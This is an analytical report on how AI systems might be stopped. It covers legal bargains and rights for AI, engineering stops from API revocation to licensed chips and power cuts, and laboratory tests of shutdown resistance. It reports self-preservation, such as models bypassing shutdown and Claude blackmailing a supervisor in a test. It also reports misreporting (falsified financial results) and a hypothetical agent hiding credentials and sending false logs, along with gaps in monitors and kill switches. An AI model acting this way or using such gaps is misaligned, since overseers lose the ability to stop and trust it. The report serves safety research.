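The figure of 1,667 exchanges holds only if a distant exchange is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future generally just means more exchanges are needed, but this is mistaken. If the first exchange is worth 3 and each later one is worth γ times the one before, an endless series totals 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. With γ = 0.99, the total never passes 300. A 1% chance that the company deletes or retrains the system before the next exchange has the same effect, so a company that often replaces its models would have to offer more than 50 per exchange. The two sides also must not know which exchange will be the last, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, because each would then do best to attack at that point. A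 fixed retirement date could create this problem.

Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work much better itself. If it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the energy for itself.

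Studies of human conflict give the idea some support. In one randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But AI systems, unlike the people in such studies, could copy themselves or be retrained between one exchange and the next.

### Suspension with a right to review

Critics of AI rights, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, worry that rights would outlaw the off-switch. Alexander and Simon reply that the law could recognise an AI system as a person and still require it to have an off-switch. They mean hypothetical future systems with the legal status of natural persons, as humans have. A state can already dissolve a corporation at its discretion, so an AI with only corporate status would present no legal obstacle to shutdown and have no assurance of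 survival.

They suppose that an AI person would have a right to *continuity of existence*, which would protect it from permanent deletion. A reversible off-switch would not violate this right. It would restrict only the system's liberty, as quarantine restricts a person's. Courts that balance liberty against public safety look for the least restrictive measure that works, so they would allow a suspension if it was enough to protect people.

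The procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. A trusted monitoring system, itself without personhood, detects published indicators of danger and suspends the AI person at once. AI persons also undertake to report dangerous tendencies in themselves.
2. A board of humans and AI persons reviews the case and either restores the system or extends the suspension. The suspended system can't attend, so an agent it chose in advance represents it.
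3. Further reviews follow at fixed intervals. The government has to justify each extension, perhaps by showing that no new technique would make the system safe to restart.

If the system has already done serious harm, a trial with a higher burden of proof replaces the review, and the penalty might include deletion. Alexander and Simon expect suspending a system on a prediction alone to be the most controversial step. They also stress the periodic reviews, because a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion.

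Their suggested criteria for personhood include a robust inclination to act morally, so a system that nobody could align would probably not qualify, even though safety matters most for such systems. They accept that it would presumably resist its off-switch. The guarantee would therefore go mainly to systems that need less persuading to comply. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, intend the rights they propose for misaligned systems, which pursue goals that people do not want.

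### What a promise of restart is worth to a system

Alexander and Simon argue that with a legal guarantee of preservation and review, a system would lose less by accepting shutdown, and plausibly less than it would by resisting. They present this as a change to the off-switch game, but it fits the resist-or-comply inequality better, because the robot in the off-switch game cares only about the human's good and a guarantee of its own survival would not affect its choice.

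For a system with goals of its own, the payoff from complying can be written as

*y* = *s* × *r* × *R*

where *s* is the chance that the saved copy survives, *r* is the chance that someone restarts it if it does, and *R* is what running again would be worth to the system. With invented values of 0.9, 0.5 and 80, complying is worth 36. If nobody is likely to restart the copy, and *r* is only 0.05, complying is worth 3.6, however safe the storage.

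A developer's promise to keep its models raises only *s*. Alexander and Simon report that in November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic cited the models' welfare as a reason, and Alexander and Simon take the commitment as evidence that preservation is affordable. As they describe it, the commitment covers the weights but not the state of each running system, and it does not promise a restart. The wholesale firm's agent would lose its memory of the morning's work unless the firm saved it separately.

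The value of running again, *R*, depends on the system's goals. If the agent's goal is to send the price list today, a restart next month is worth nothing to it. A system with a deadline therefore gives up future opportunities when it is suspended, although Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep and say that the system gives up none. Retraining, which they suggest courts might order as a treatment for a dangerous system, could also lower *R*, because a restart with different goals could be worth as little as deletion by the system's present goals.

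### Deals with systems that may be misaligned

Developers could make some offers without any change in the law. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses them as *rewarding cooperation* in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* A developer might, for example, offer a system that may be secretly misaligned a reward and an amnesty for revealing its misalignment, or for admitting that it deliberately did badly on a test. To avoid rewarding invented confessions, the developer could look for reports that lead to evidence its staff can check independently. Carlsmith is wary of adding threats of punishment, for both moral and practical reasons.

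The developer may not know what to offer a system that hides its goals. Carlsmith suggests saving a copy of the system and examining it later, when researchers have better methods of reading a model's goals from its internal workings. The developer could then compensate the system with something that serves those goals.

He also considers benefits, such as legal protections, that systems would receive whether or not they cooperated. These can still favour cooperation, because a system that seized power would no longer depend on the legal order that provides them. The effect is small for a weak system, however. If a benefit worth *b* also goes to systems that resist and fail, it adds only *q* × *b* to the advantage of complying, where *q* is the system's chance of escape. If *q* is 10% and the benefit is worth 20, it adds 2, whereas a reward for compliant systems alone would add the full 20.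 Conditional rewards therefore matter most for weaker systems, where Carlsmith thinks rewards have the best prospects. A system strong enough to take control could also take the reward.

#### How the system could check the offer

Carlsmith distinguishes making an offer real from giving the system evidence that it is real. A developer can usually deliver a reward that stays within its own computers. For a reward due years later, it might use existing legal mechanisms for binding commitments. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about giving the system good evidence, because an advanced system should be good at recognising the truth and the offer would be real.

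Such offers are hard to believe because developers also deceive their models. They stage false situations to test how models behave, and some researchers have made models offers they did not intend to honour. Suppose staying silent is worth 5 to a system, confessing in response to a genuine offer is worth 10, and confessing in response to a false one is worth 0. The system would confess only if it put the probability that the offer was genuine above one half. If it had learned that three-quarters of such offers are tests, it would stay silent. Carlsmith suggests setting aside a channel that staff never use for falsehoods. This would rule out some tests, since a staged offer is convincing only if it looks like a real one.

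#### What a deal would cost

How much a developer must offer depends on how much the system wants. Suppose two systems each have a 10% chance of seizing 1,000 servers and would otherwise get nothing. One values every server equally, so the attempt is worth 100 servers to it, and the developer would have to offer more than that. The other has no use for more than ten servers, so the attempt is worth only one to it, and a guaranteed two would be enough. Carlsmith therefore expects rewards to work best on systems that small amounts of resources can largely satisfy. The developer might have to offer more if other AI systems planning to seize power made a competing offer.

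#### Who would enforce it

Nobody could enforce such a deal on the system's behalf today. Salib and Goldstein point out that under current law the other party to an AI's bargain can refuse to keep its side, and the AI's owner can confiscate whatever it earns. A deal therefore depends on the developer's record of keeping its word, or on a contract with an outside person or organisation that has legal rights. Contract rights would give the system its own claim, but to enforce it while switched off, the system would need something like the agent in Alexander and Simon's procedure, with authority to sue if the developer failed to restart it.

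### Objections to bargaining with AI systems

Humans would control the courts and the police, so they could break their promises to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein reply that breaking them would also end the gains from trade. They point out that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and non-citizen residents, who have few or no political rights, and that governments rarely tax them into ruin. But one of their footnotes describes how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. The king and nobility could do little to stop it, even though the seizures damaged the country's trade. A government may therefore honour its bargains while another powerful body breaks them.

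Payments may also fund later resistance. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer feared conflict or needed trade. They still think rights would reduce the danger on balance, because conflict is almost certain without them in their model, so at worst rights delay it. This reasoning is weaker if conflict was unlikely without rights. Suppose rights reduce the chance of conflict to 5% but triple the harm it would do, from 100 to 300. Expected harm is then 15. Without rights, it would be 100 if conflict were certain, but only 10 if the chance of conflict were 10%, in which case granting rights would increase expected harm.

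Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not improve its own capabilities without human oversight, or buy weapons or political influence, and it might have to log how it used its computing power. It would also have no right to copy itself freely or to keep its activities fully private. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the AI escape control, since the violation itself might do no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein also want people to remain able to impose losses on an AI that attacks, and they note that unilateral shutdown would help even if the off-switch worked only some of the time.

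Whether rights would make a lawful shutdown harder depends on when the hearing takes place. In Alexander and Simon's procedure, the hearing follows the suspension, so it need not delay an urgent stop, but it would delay deletion. The state would also have to pay for storage, reviews and research into making suspended systems safe. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that their scheme depends on people accepting such costs. Some American states have instead enacted or proposed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood.

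Salib and Goldstein address a related worry, that society might be unable to withdraw rights from AI systems once they had become part of everyday life. They expect that people would quickly unite to override the rights after a frightening attack. But an AI system has less reason to rely on rights that people would set aside when alarmed, so the offer becomes less credible. An AI that accumulated wealth and influence slowly might also never alarm people enough to make them act.

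With present systems, it is unclear who the other party to a bargain would be. The wholesale firm's agent, for example, uses the same weights as the agents of many other firms, so a promise to restart "it" could refer to the model, to the firm's saved settings and memory, or to that morning's run. Alexander and Simon observe that a single language model runs as billions of short-lived, overlapping instances, which may adopt different personas. A persona can be fairly consistent across instances, but they do not think this is enough to hold a system to a promise, so they do not propose rights for current language models.

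Salib and Goldstein reply that their approach doesn't require an AI to be conscious, only to respond to incentives in pursuit of its goals. Those responses would still have to be stable. If rewording an offer changes a model's answer, a developer cannot tell what terms it would accept or whether it would keep to the deal later. Small, immediate rewards are less exposed to this problem, because a reward given during a task requires preferences that last only until the task is finished. Carlsmith notes that many of the tasks people want AI systems to do require only short-term goals.

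## Engineering analysis: stops that do not need the system's consent

A unilateral stop requires no bargain with the system. Feldgoise and colleagues sort such stops by *intervention level*, from the software that lets an agent act online down to the hardware and buildings it runs on. For the wholesale firm's agent, the levels look roughly like this:

| Level | What the stop removes | Who can carry it out | What else may stop |
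|---|---|---|---|
| User and API access | The agent's access to the model | The model's developer | The firm's other agents on the same account |
| Credentials and tool permissions | Passwords for email, files and payments | The firm's administrator, or the company behind each service | Other programs that use the same password |
| Agent software | The program that carries out the model's requests | The firm, or the company that hosts the agent | Tasks the agent has half finished |
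| Network | The server's connections | The data centre and its internet providers | Everything else on the same connection |
| Servers | The machine | The cloud provider or data-centre operator | Other customers' work on that machine |
| Chips | The processor's ability to compute | The operator today, and a licensing body in some proposals | All work on the chip |
| Electrical power | The building's supply | The operator, the utility or the grid operator | The whole data centre |

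### Access, credentials and software

The developer can suspend the firm's access to its API, the interface through which customers' programs send text to the model and receive its replies. Within seconds, the agent's program stops receiving replies and has nothing further to carry out. This works even if the agent has copied its settings and memory to a rented server abroad, because the copy still needs the model. It fails if the agent can use another account, another model or another company that serves the same model, or if the firm has its own copy of the weights.

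A developer can also block an *IP address*, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Feldgoise and colleagues list address filtering and API restrictions among the measures for dealing with a malicious customer of a commercial model. Both can also block legitimate use, because the firm's payroll agent may use the same account and everyone in the office may share one address.

One way to stop an AI agent is to block the credentials it needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product that does this, Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product can only block credentials it knows about. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue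 AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report on emergency power cuts, says that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators.

Revocation may also be slower than it looks. Many services accept a *token*, a signed pass that is valid for a set time, without checking with its issuer at each use. If the firm's mail service accepts hour-long tokens, the agent may be able to send email for up to an hour after the administrator revokes its access. If the service checked every request with the issuer instead, revocation would take effect at once, but a fault at the issuer would lock out every employee as well.

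The most precise stop is to end the agent's process, which takes about a second and leaves the firm's other software running. The main risk is half-finished work. If the process ends after the agent has paid a supplier but before it has recorded the payment, the next run may pay again. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the software record each step before starting it.

A developer can also withdraw a model from all its customers, as Anthropic did in June 2026. This stops even agents that were working properly, but not copies of the model outside the developer's control.

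### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

A fast stop is of little use if nobody orders it until the next day. OpenAI overhauled its response procedures after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but in the procedure described so far, people still decide whether to stop an agent. An AI monitor reads the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, and alerts staff if the agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

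Under this rule, staff who are still unsure after half an hour must stop the agent. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, so a half-hour review would have left plenty of time. But only an automatic pause would be fast enough to stop an agent that could do its damage in five minutes.

Automatic pauses can cause many needless interruptions, because dangerous acts are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's agents perform 100,000 tasks a day, one of which is dangerous. A monitor catches a dangerous task 90% of the time and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, so it raises about 100 false alarms a day and 0.9 genuine ones. Pausing at every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping one dangerous task outweighs the harm of about 111 needless pauses. That could easily be true of a ten-second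 pause of one agent, but might not be true of shutting down a hospital's scheduling system. If staff reviewed alarms before any pause and cleared 95 of the 100 false ones, the developer would pause only five harmless tasks a day, but pauses for genuine alarms would also be delayed. A developer might therefore automate brief, narrow pauses and leave broad shutdowns to people.

Monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten, so its average detection rate was between 23% and 47%. METR, a research nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

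A pause triggered by an agent's chain of thought is only partly unilateral. Staff can impose it whatever the agent does, but it is triggered only if the agent's written reasoning reveals what the agent is doing or planning.

### Networks and servers

A network stop can be as narrow as temporarily blocking one address or as broad as disconnecting many networks from each other. The firm's administrator can block the agent's server in seconds with a firewall, a filter on network traffic. Isolating a whole data centre against its operator's wishes is much harder. Colgan and colleagues point out that authorities would have to reach many private companies, including long-distance carriers and the exchanges where networks meet, and that one missed path would defeat the effort. If a building had six connections run by six companies, and each company independently had a 90% chance of acting within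 an hour, the chance of cutting all six within the hour would be 53%.

Isolation also leaves the system running. It can no longer send email or move money, but it could act again as soon as someone restored the connection. Staff who normally manage the servers remotely would need a separate control line or a person in the building to reach them.

Stopping the servers ends the computation. A cloud provider can halt a rented machine remotely, and a data-centre operator can switch off a rack. Large AI systems run across many machines, so the operator has to know which ones to stop. Colgan and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could host a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one.

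The operator must also be willing to use the stop. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue. It says that AI companies that saw models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as the model being too incompetent to succeed. Those judgements may have been right at the time, but a company that profits from a system is poorly placed to make them alone.

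### Chips that need a licence to run

Chips attract interest as a place to intervene because people can track them. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a paper by academic and industry researchers, some from OpenAI, which argues that people can detect AI computing hardware and measure how much of it exists, and that suppliers can deny it to particular users. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, which makes common rules easier to enforce.

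A data-centre operator can already disconnect a chip. Some designs would give that power to an outside body as well. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, proposed chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". A chip design that James Petrie published in 2025 relies on the same principle. In outline, such a chip works like this:

1. The chip generates a fresh random number and sends it to the licensing body.
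2. If the licensing body approves, it combines the number with an allowance, such as a week of use, and signs the result with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. It also checks that the licence contains the number it has just sent, so an old licence won't work.
4. The chip runs and counts down its allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives a new licence.

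To shut the chip down, the licensing body stops issuing licences. No command has to reach the chip, so a cut cable leads to a shutdown rather than preventing one. The AI system on the chip takes no part in the exchange. Petrie's design repeats the check in thousands of small circuits spread across each chip, so that tampering with a few would not unlock the rest.

The shorter the licence, the faster the stop works. With week-long licences, a stop ordered at a random moment takes three and a half days on average. With hour-long licences it takes half an hour. But 100,000 chips would then need 2.4 million licences a day, and a fault lasting more than an hour at the licensing body would halt them all. Long licences therefore work better as a backstop, with the operator's ordinary controls providing the fast stop.

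A licence also applies to hardware, whatever program is running on it. The licensing body would have to know which chips the dangerous system was using, and stopping those chips would stop everything else running on them too.

Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist, but that CNAS thinks engineers would need to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. CNAS also says that countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate to include the mechanism in all such chips. A system able to run on chips already in use without the mechanism could continue operating.

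### Cutting the power

Turning off the power, as Turing suggested, is still the popular answer to a machine that people cannot control. Colgan and colleagues examined whether American authorities could do this today and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and legally.

They treat a power cut as the last of six rungs on a ladder of responses, because it is the least precise and costs the most. The earlier rungs are monitoring, voluntary disconnection or revocation of credentials, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the building by its operator, and compelled disconnection from the network. A government would need the last rung only if these had failed, and Colgan and colleagues give four ways that could happen:

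- The developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to act, because the system is operating autonomously.
- The system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it.
- Nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

Colgan and colleagues argue that all four could occur at once without extraordinary bad luck, because a capable, hostile system could bring them about by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

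#### The scenario

The example is a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, rather than one that threatens civilisation, because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that severe.

A mid-sized firm gets a licence to run a leading developer's model privately. It trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in rented space at a *colocation* data centre, which houses many companies' computers. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware, so the developer cannot stop the agent.

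Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what to revoke. It begins extracting payments presented as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people defending against it. It sends the firm false logs throughout, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

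In this scenario, shutdown by the developer and revocation of credentials have both failed, and the firm doesn't know it has a problem. The data-centre operator could still switch off the machines, but it might be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court could order an unwilling operator to act, though that would take time.

#### Why an order to cut the power could fail

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes for such an order, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, backup power at data centres, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

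Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that American grid rules don't provide for the sudden, urgent disconnection of an industrial site. The rules weren't written for a situation in which software in one building could harm people thousands of miles away and require an immediate response. Authorities might eventually obtain a court order to disconnect the site, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

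The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has recently used them for other purposes. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, describe how President Trump directed the Department of Energy to use powers designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to keep utilities from retiring old coal plants. A president might try to stretch such powers to disconnect a data centre, but the legality would be open to dispute.

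An emergency order of October 2026 comes closer to what a shutdown would require. It allows an electricity distributor to direct large customers to switch to backup power if needed to prevent blackouts (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). But such an order is meant to relieve the grid, and the computers keep running on backup power.

Backup power is the main physical obstacle to stopping an AI system by cutting its grid electricity. In July 2026, a transmission line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, caused many of them to switch to backup power. pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) reports that demand on the grid fell almost instantly by more than 3 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Data centres in the same area also ran on backup power for several days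 after a substation fire in 2025, according to Virginia's environmental regulator, cited in Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*.

If a utility disconnected the colocation data centre, the centre's generators would therefore probably start. To stop the agent, someone would also have to switch off the generators or wait for their fuel to run out, and an operator that refused to shut down its servers could refuse to shut down its generators too. A grid cut is least effective when the operator will not cooperate, which is when a government would most want to use it.

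Some new data centres will depend on the grid even less. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), 59 data centres with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts plan to build their own power sources, such as gas turbines and fuel cells. Local opposition and concerns about reliability may prevent some of these projects. To cut power to sites that run mainly on their own gas supply, an authority would have to shut off the fuel.

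#### Effects on the rest of the grid

Disconnecting large data centres can also harm other electricity users. A grid must balance supply and demand, and Roberts (2026), in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*, warns that a sudden drop in data-centre demand could cascade into widespread blackouts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued a formal warning about this in May 2026. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory *ride-through* rules, which would require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances.

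Such rules need not conflict with a deliberate shutdown. A grid operator with advance notice could reduce the load in stages and lower supply to match. That would protect other users but take longer, and it would be easiest with the data centre's help.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and that disconnecting sites from the grid is a weak backstop at best. They criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Their analysis covers only American authority over sites where leading American models run, so it leaves open whether another country's law would allow a faster cutoff.

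### Options against a system that has spread worldwide

The measures described so far act on a known account, machine or building. In a 2025 assessment for RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer examined three ways governments could respond to a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. The options were to disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the internet, or use a specialised "tool AI" to hunt the rogue system.

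Shutting down the internet could make it harder for the system to spread and coordinate its copies, but Vermeer expects it to severely disrupt essential services. He also doubts that it would fully work, because the internet is global and has many redundant routes. An electromagnetic pulse is even less selective, since it damages electronics regardless of what they are running, including equipment people would need for recovery.

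A tool AI could be more precise, for example by finding and disabling copies of the rogue system. Vermeer considers this speculative. The tool might not work against a sophisticated opponent and might itself escape control. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution once a rogue AI has spread globally. His assessment is preliminary, but it gives a strong reason to put resources into stopping a system before it spreads.

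### What a unilateral stop still depends on

Even a unilateral stop needs people to notice the problem, find the system and act before it can move. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an online essay, says that shutting down servers or data centres faster may help only slightly if a system's power grows very rapidly. The problem is worse if nobody notices the growth. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. It also finds no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

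The time people have to order a stop depends partly on what the system has to move. An agent's settings and memory may be small enough to copy in seconds, but the copy still needs a model to run on. Model weights take longer. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, so a data centre that limits outgoing traffic gives people more time. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere before people detect it and issue the order. They note that some agents already seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device.

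The switch is another possible point of failure. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* lists ways a model might resist shutdown, including disabling the switch, copying itself and hiding its motives. A stop only appears unilateral if it depends on a program the agent can alter or a record it can falsify.

People could also misuse the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article, opposes an American bill that would require companies to build one in. The engineering concern behind the article is serious, because a single control that can halt many AI systems is valuable to a criminal or a hostile state, especially if hospitals and utilities depend on those systems.

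Requiring several people to approve a shutdown makes misuse harder but can delay a genuine stop. Suppose three officials each hold a key. An attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of any one key, and each official has a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency, independently of the others.

| Keys required | Chance that an attacker can trigger a shutdown | Chance that officials can order one in an emergency |
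|---|---|---|
| One | 14% | 99.9% |
| Two | 0.7% | 97% |
| Three | 0.01% | 73% |

Requiring two keys reduces availability only slightly and removes most of the danger from an attacker. These figures hold only if the officials' failures are independent. If all three relied on the same phone network to confirm an order, one outage could block the shutdown however many keys it required. The officials would therefore need a separate way to reach one another and the people who operate the switch.

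## Laboratory tests: how models respond to a shutdown order

Even an operator who can cut off an agent by force needs to know how often it would stop when told to. Researchers study this by giving a language model a task, ordering it to stop before it finishes, and recording what it does next. Refusal rates range from zero to more than 90% of runs. Much of the difference comes from how clearly the order is worded, whether the model can tell who sent it, and what the researchers count as a refusal.

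### The interrupted maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. The models fetched each problem by running a command. Partway through, they received a warning that running the command again would shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

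Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He finds this unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to see the shutdown as more than an interruption. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Adding that the models should comply even if it interfered with their task reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

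Thorstad argues that these results are weak evidence about whether future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The study used one harmless task, and most of the resistance that persisted despite a clear instruction came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. The low stakes are not entirely reassuring, though, because some models bypassed a shutdown to finish a few maths problems.

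### Self-preservation, task completion or unclear instructions

A model might bypass a shutdown to preserve itself, to finish its task, or because it misunderstood which instruction mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, tried to tell these explanations apart. The team ran a modified version of Palisade's test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each set of instructions.

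| What the team told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve them, but comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown means the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with the shutdown order arriving after the answers | 100% |

The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. A model that first tried to save its answers therefore failed, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned completing the task or keeping its progress.

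Google DeepMind concludes that unclear priorities explain the behaviour better than a survival drive. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it faced being wiped, but Gemini complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs under the clarified instructions. The Google DeepMind team still sees a danger of accidents, because users cannot foresee every conflict between their instructions.

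The reanalysis did not include Grok 4, the model that had resisted most under clear instructions. Even with no failures in 1,000 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 30 failures in 10,000 shutdown orders. Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work everywhere. In its version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance less than Google DeepMind's wording did. An operator would therefore have to test the exact wording of a stop order, whatever the model's motive.

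The two teams disagree less than the title of Google DeepMind's study suggests. Palisade also attributes the behaviour to unfinished work, as the title of its paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, indicates. The teams still disagree about whether resisting shutdown to finish a task is itself evidence of a deeper problem.

In the discussion beneath Google DeepMind's study, one commenter argues that the model's resistance to shutdown is self-preservation, because the model reasoned, like Omohundro's chess robot, that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal. The commenter adds that an explicit instruction can outweigh this reasoning, but that developers cannot write one for every harmful act that might help a model finish a task. One of the investigators replies that avoiding a particular shutdown to finish a particular task is different from a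 general tendency towards self-preservation acquired in training. He thinks the first is enough to explain the results but does not rule out the second. The commenter answers that the general tendency requires only the same reasoning applied to more tasks, and expects it to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

If the commenter is right, models trained on longer tasks should need stronger instructions before they accept a shutdown. This can be tested, but one short task and a few models are not enough to settle the question.

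### Threats of replacement

In the maths test, the shutdown was already under way, but other experiments give a model a chance to dissuade the person who would order it. In the best known, Claude read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and notes that other developers' models also resorted to blackmail.

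In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put four models in charge of a simulated company's financial reports. They told each model that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal and that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made a profit for two years and then a loss for three. In five trials per model, every report for the profitable years was accurate. For the third year of losses, three of the models reported a false profit in four of the five trials, and the fourth did so in two. Some also altered the underlying records.

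The threat of dismissal may have caused the false reports, but a model might also falsify a bad result because it treats a profit as the goal of its job. Comparing the profitable years with the loss-making ones does not separate these explanations, because the models had no bad results to hide in the profitable years. Trials with the same losses but no threat would help to separate them.

Lu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 scenarios with a safe choice that could lead to the model's shutdown and a risky choice that would preserve it. They asked 20 models to answer each scenario twice, once with thoughts for users to read and once with "inner" thoughts that would stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat made the risky choice in 0.9% of its visible answers and 92.7% of its inner ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5% and 2.9%, and it refused to answer about a third of the time.

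The researchers treat the inner answers as a better guide to what a model would do. However, asking a model for thoughts that it will conceal may suggest to the model that it should have something to hide. One Qwen model showed the opposite pattern, making risky choices in 25.3% of its visible answers and only 1.3% of its inner ones. The answers are therefore weak evidence of a hidden wish to survive.

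Evidence from inside the models is somewhat stronger. Lu and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, associated with self-preservation, that correlated with the risky behaviour. Adjusting the pattern changed how the models behaved. This suggests that the risky choices are related to self-preservation, although a model playing a character that fears shutdown might show the same pattern.

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in scenarios where nobody asks for anything harmful and a safe course of action is available, and found that risky actions were common across the models. One group of scenarios concerns "resisting shutdown or restrictions". A second model judges whether the agent took a particular risky action, such as deceiving someone or violating their privacy, so the rate for this group measures how often a scenario built around shutdown or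 restrictions led to misconduct. This may differ from how often a model refuses to stop.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to separate self-preservation from other influences by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, a model might approve of replacing another system but, given identical facts, oppose its own replacement. An unfinished task or an unclear instruction could not easily explain that difference.

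### What training changed

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. The company's experiments suggest that the method of training matters as much as the amount. Training a model on examples in which it resisted similar temptations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote those examples to include the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%.

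A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, achieved the same improvement. The model never faces a threat itself in these examples. Anthropic expects such training to carry over better to new situations because it resembles the test less.

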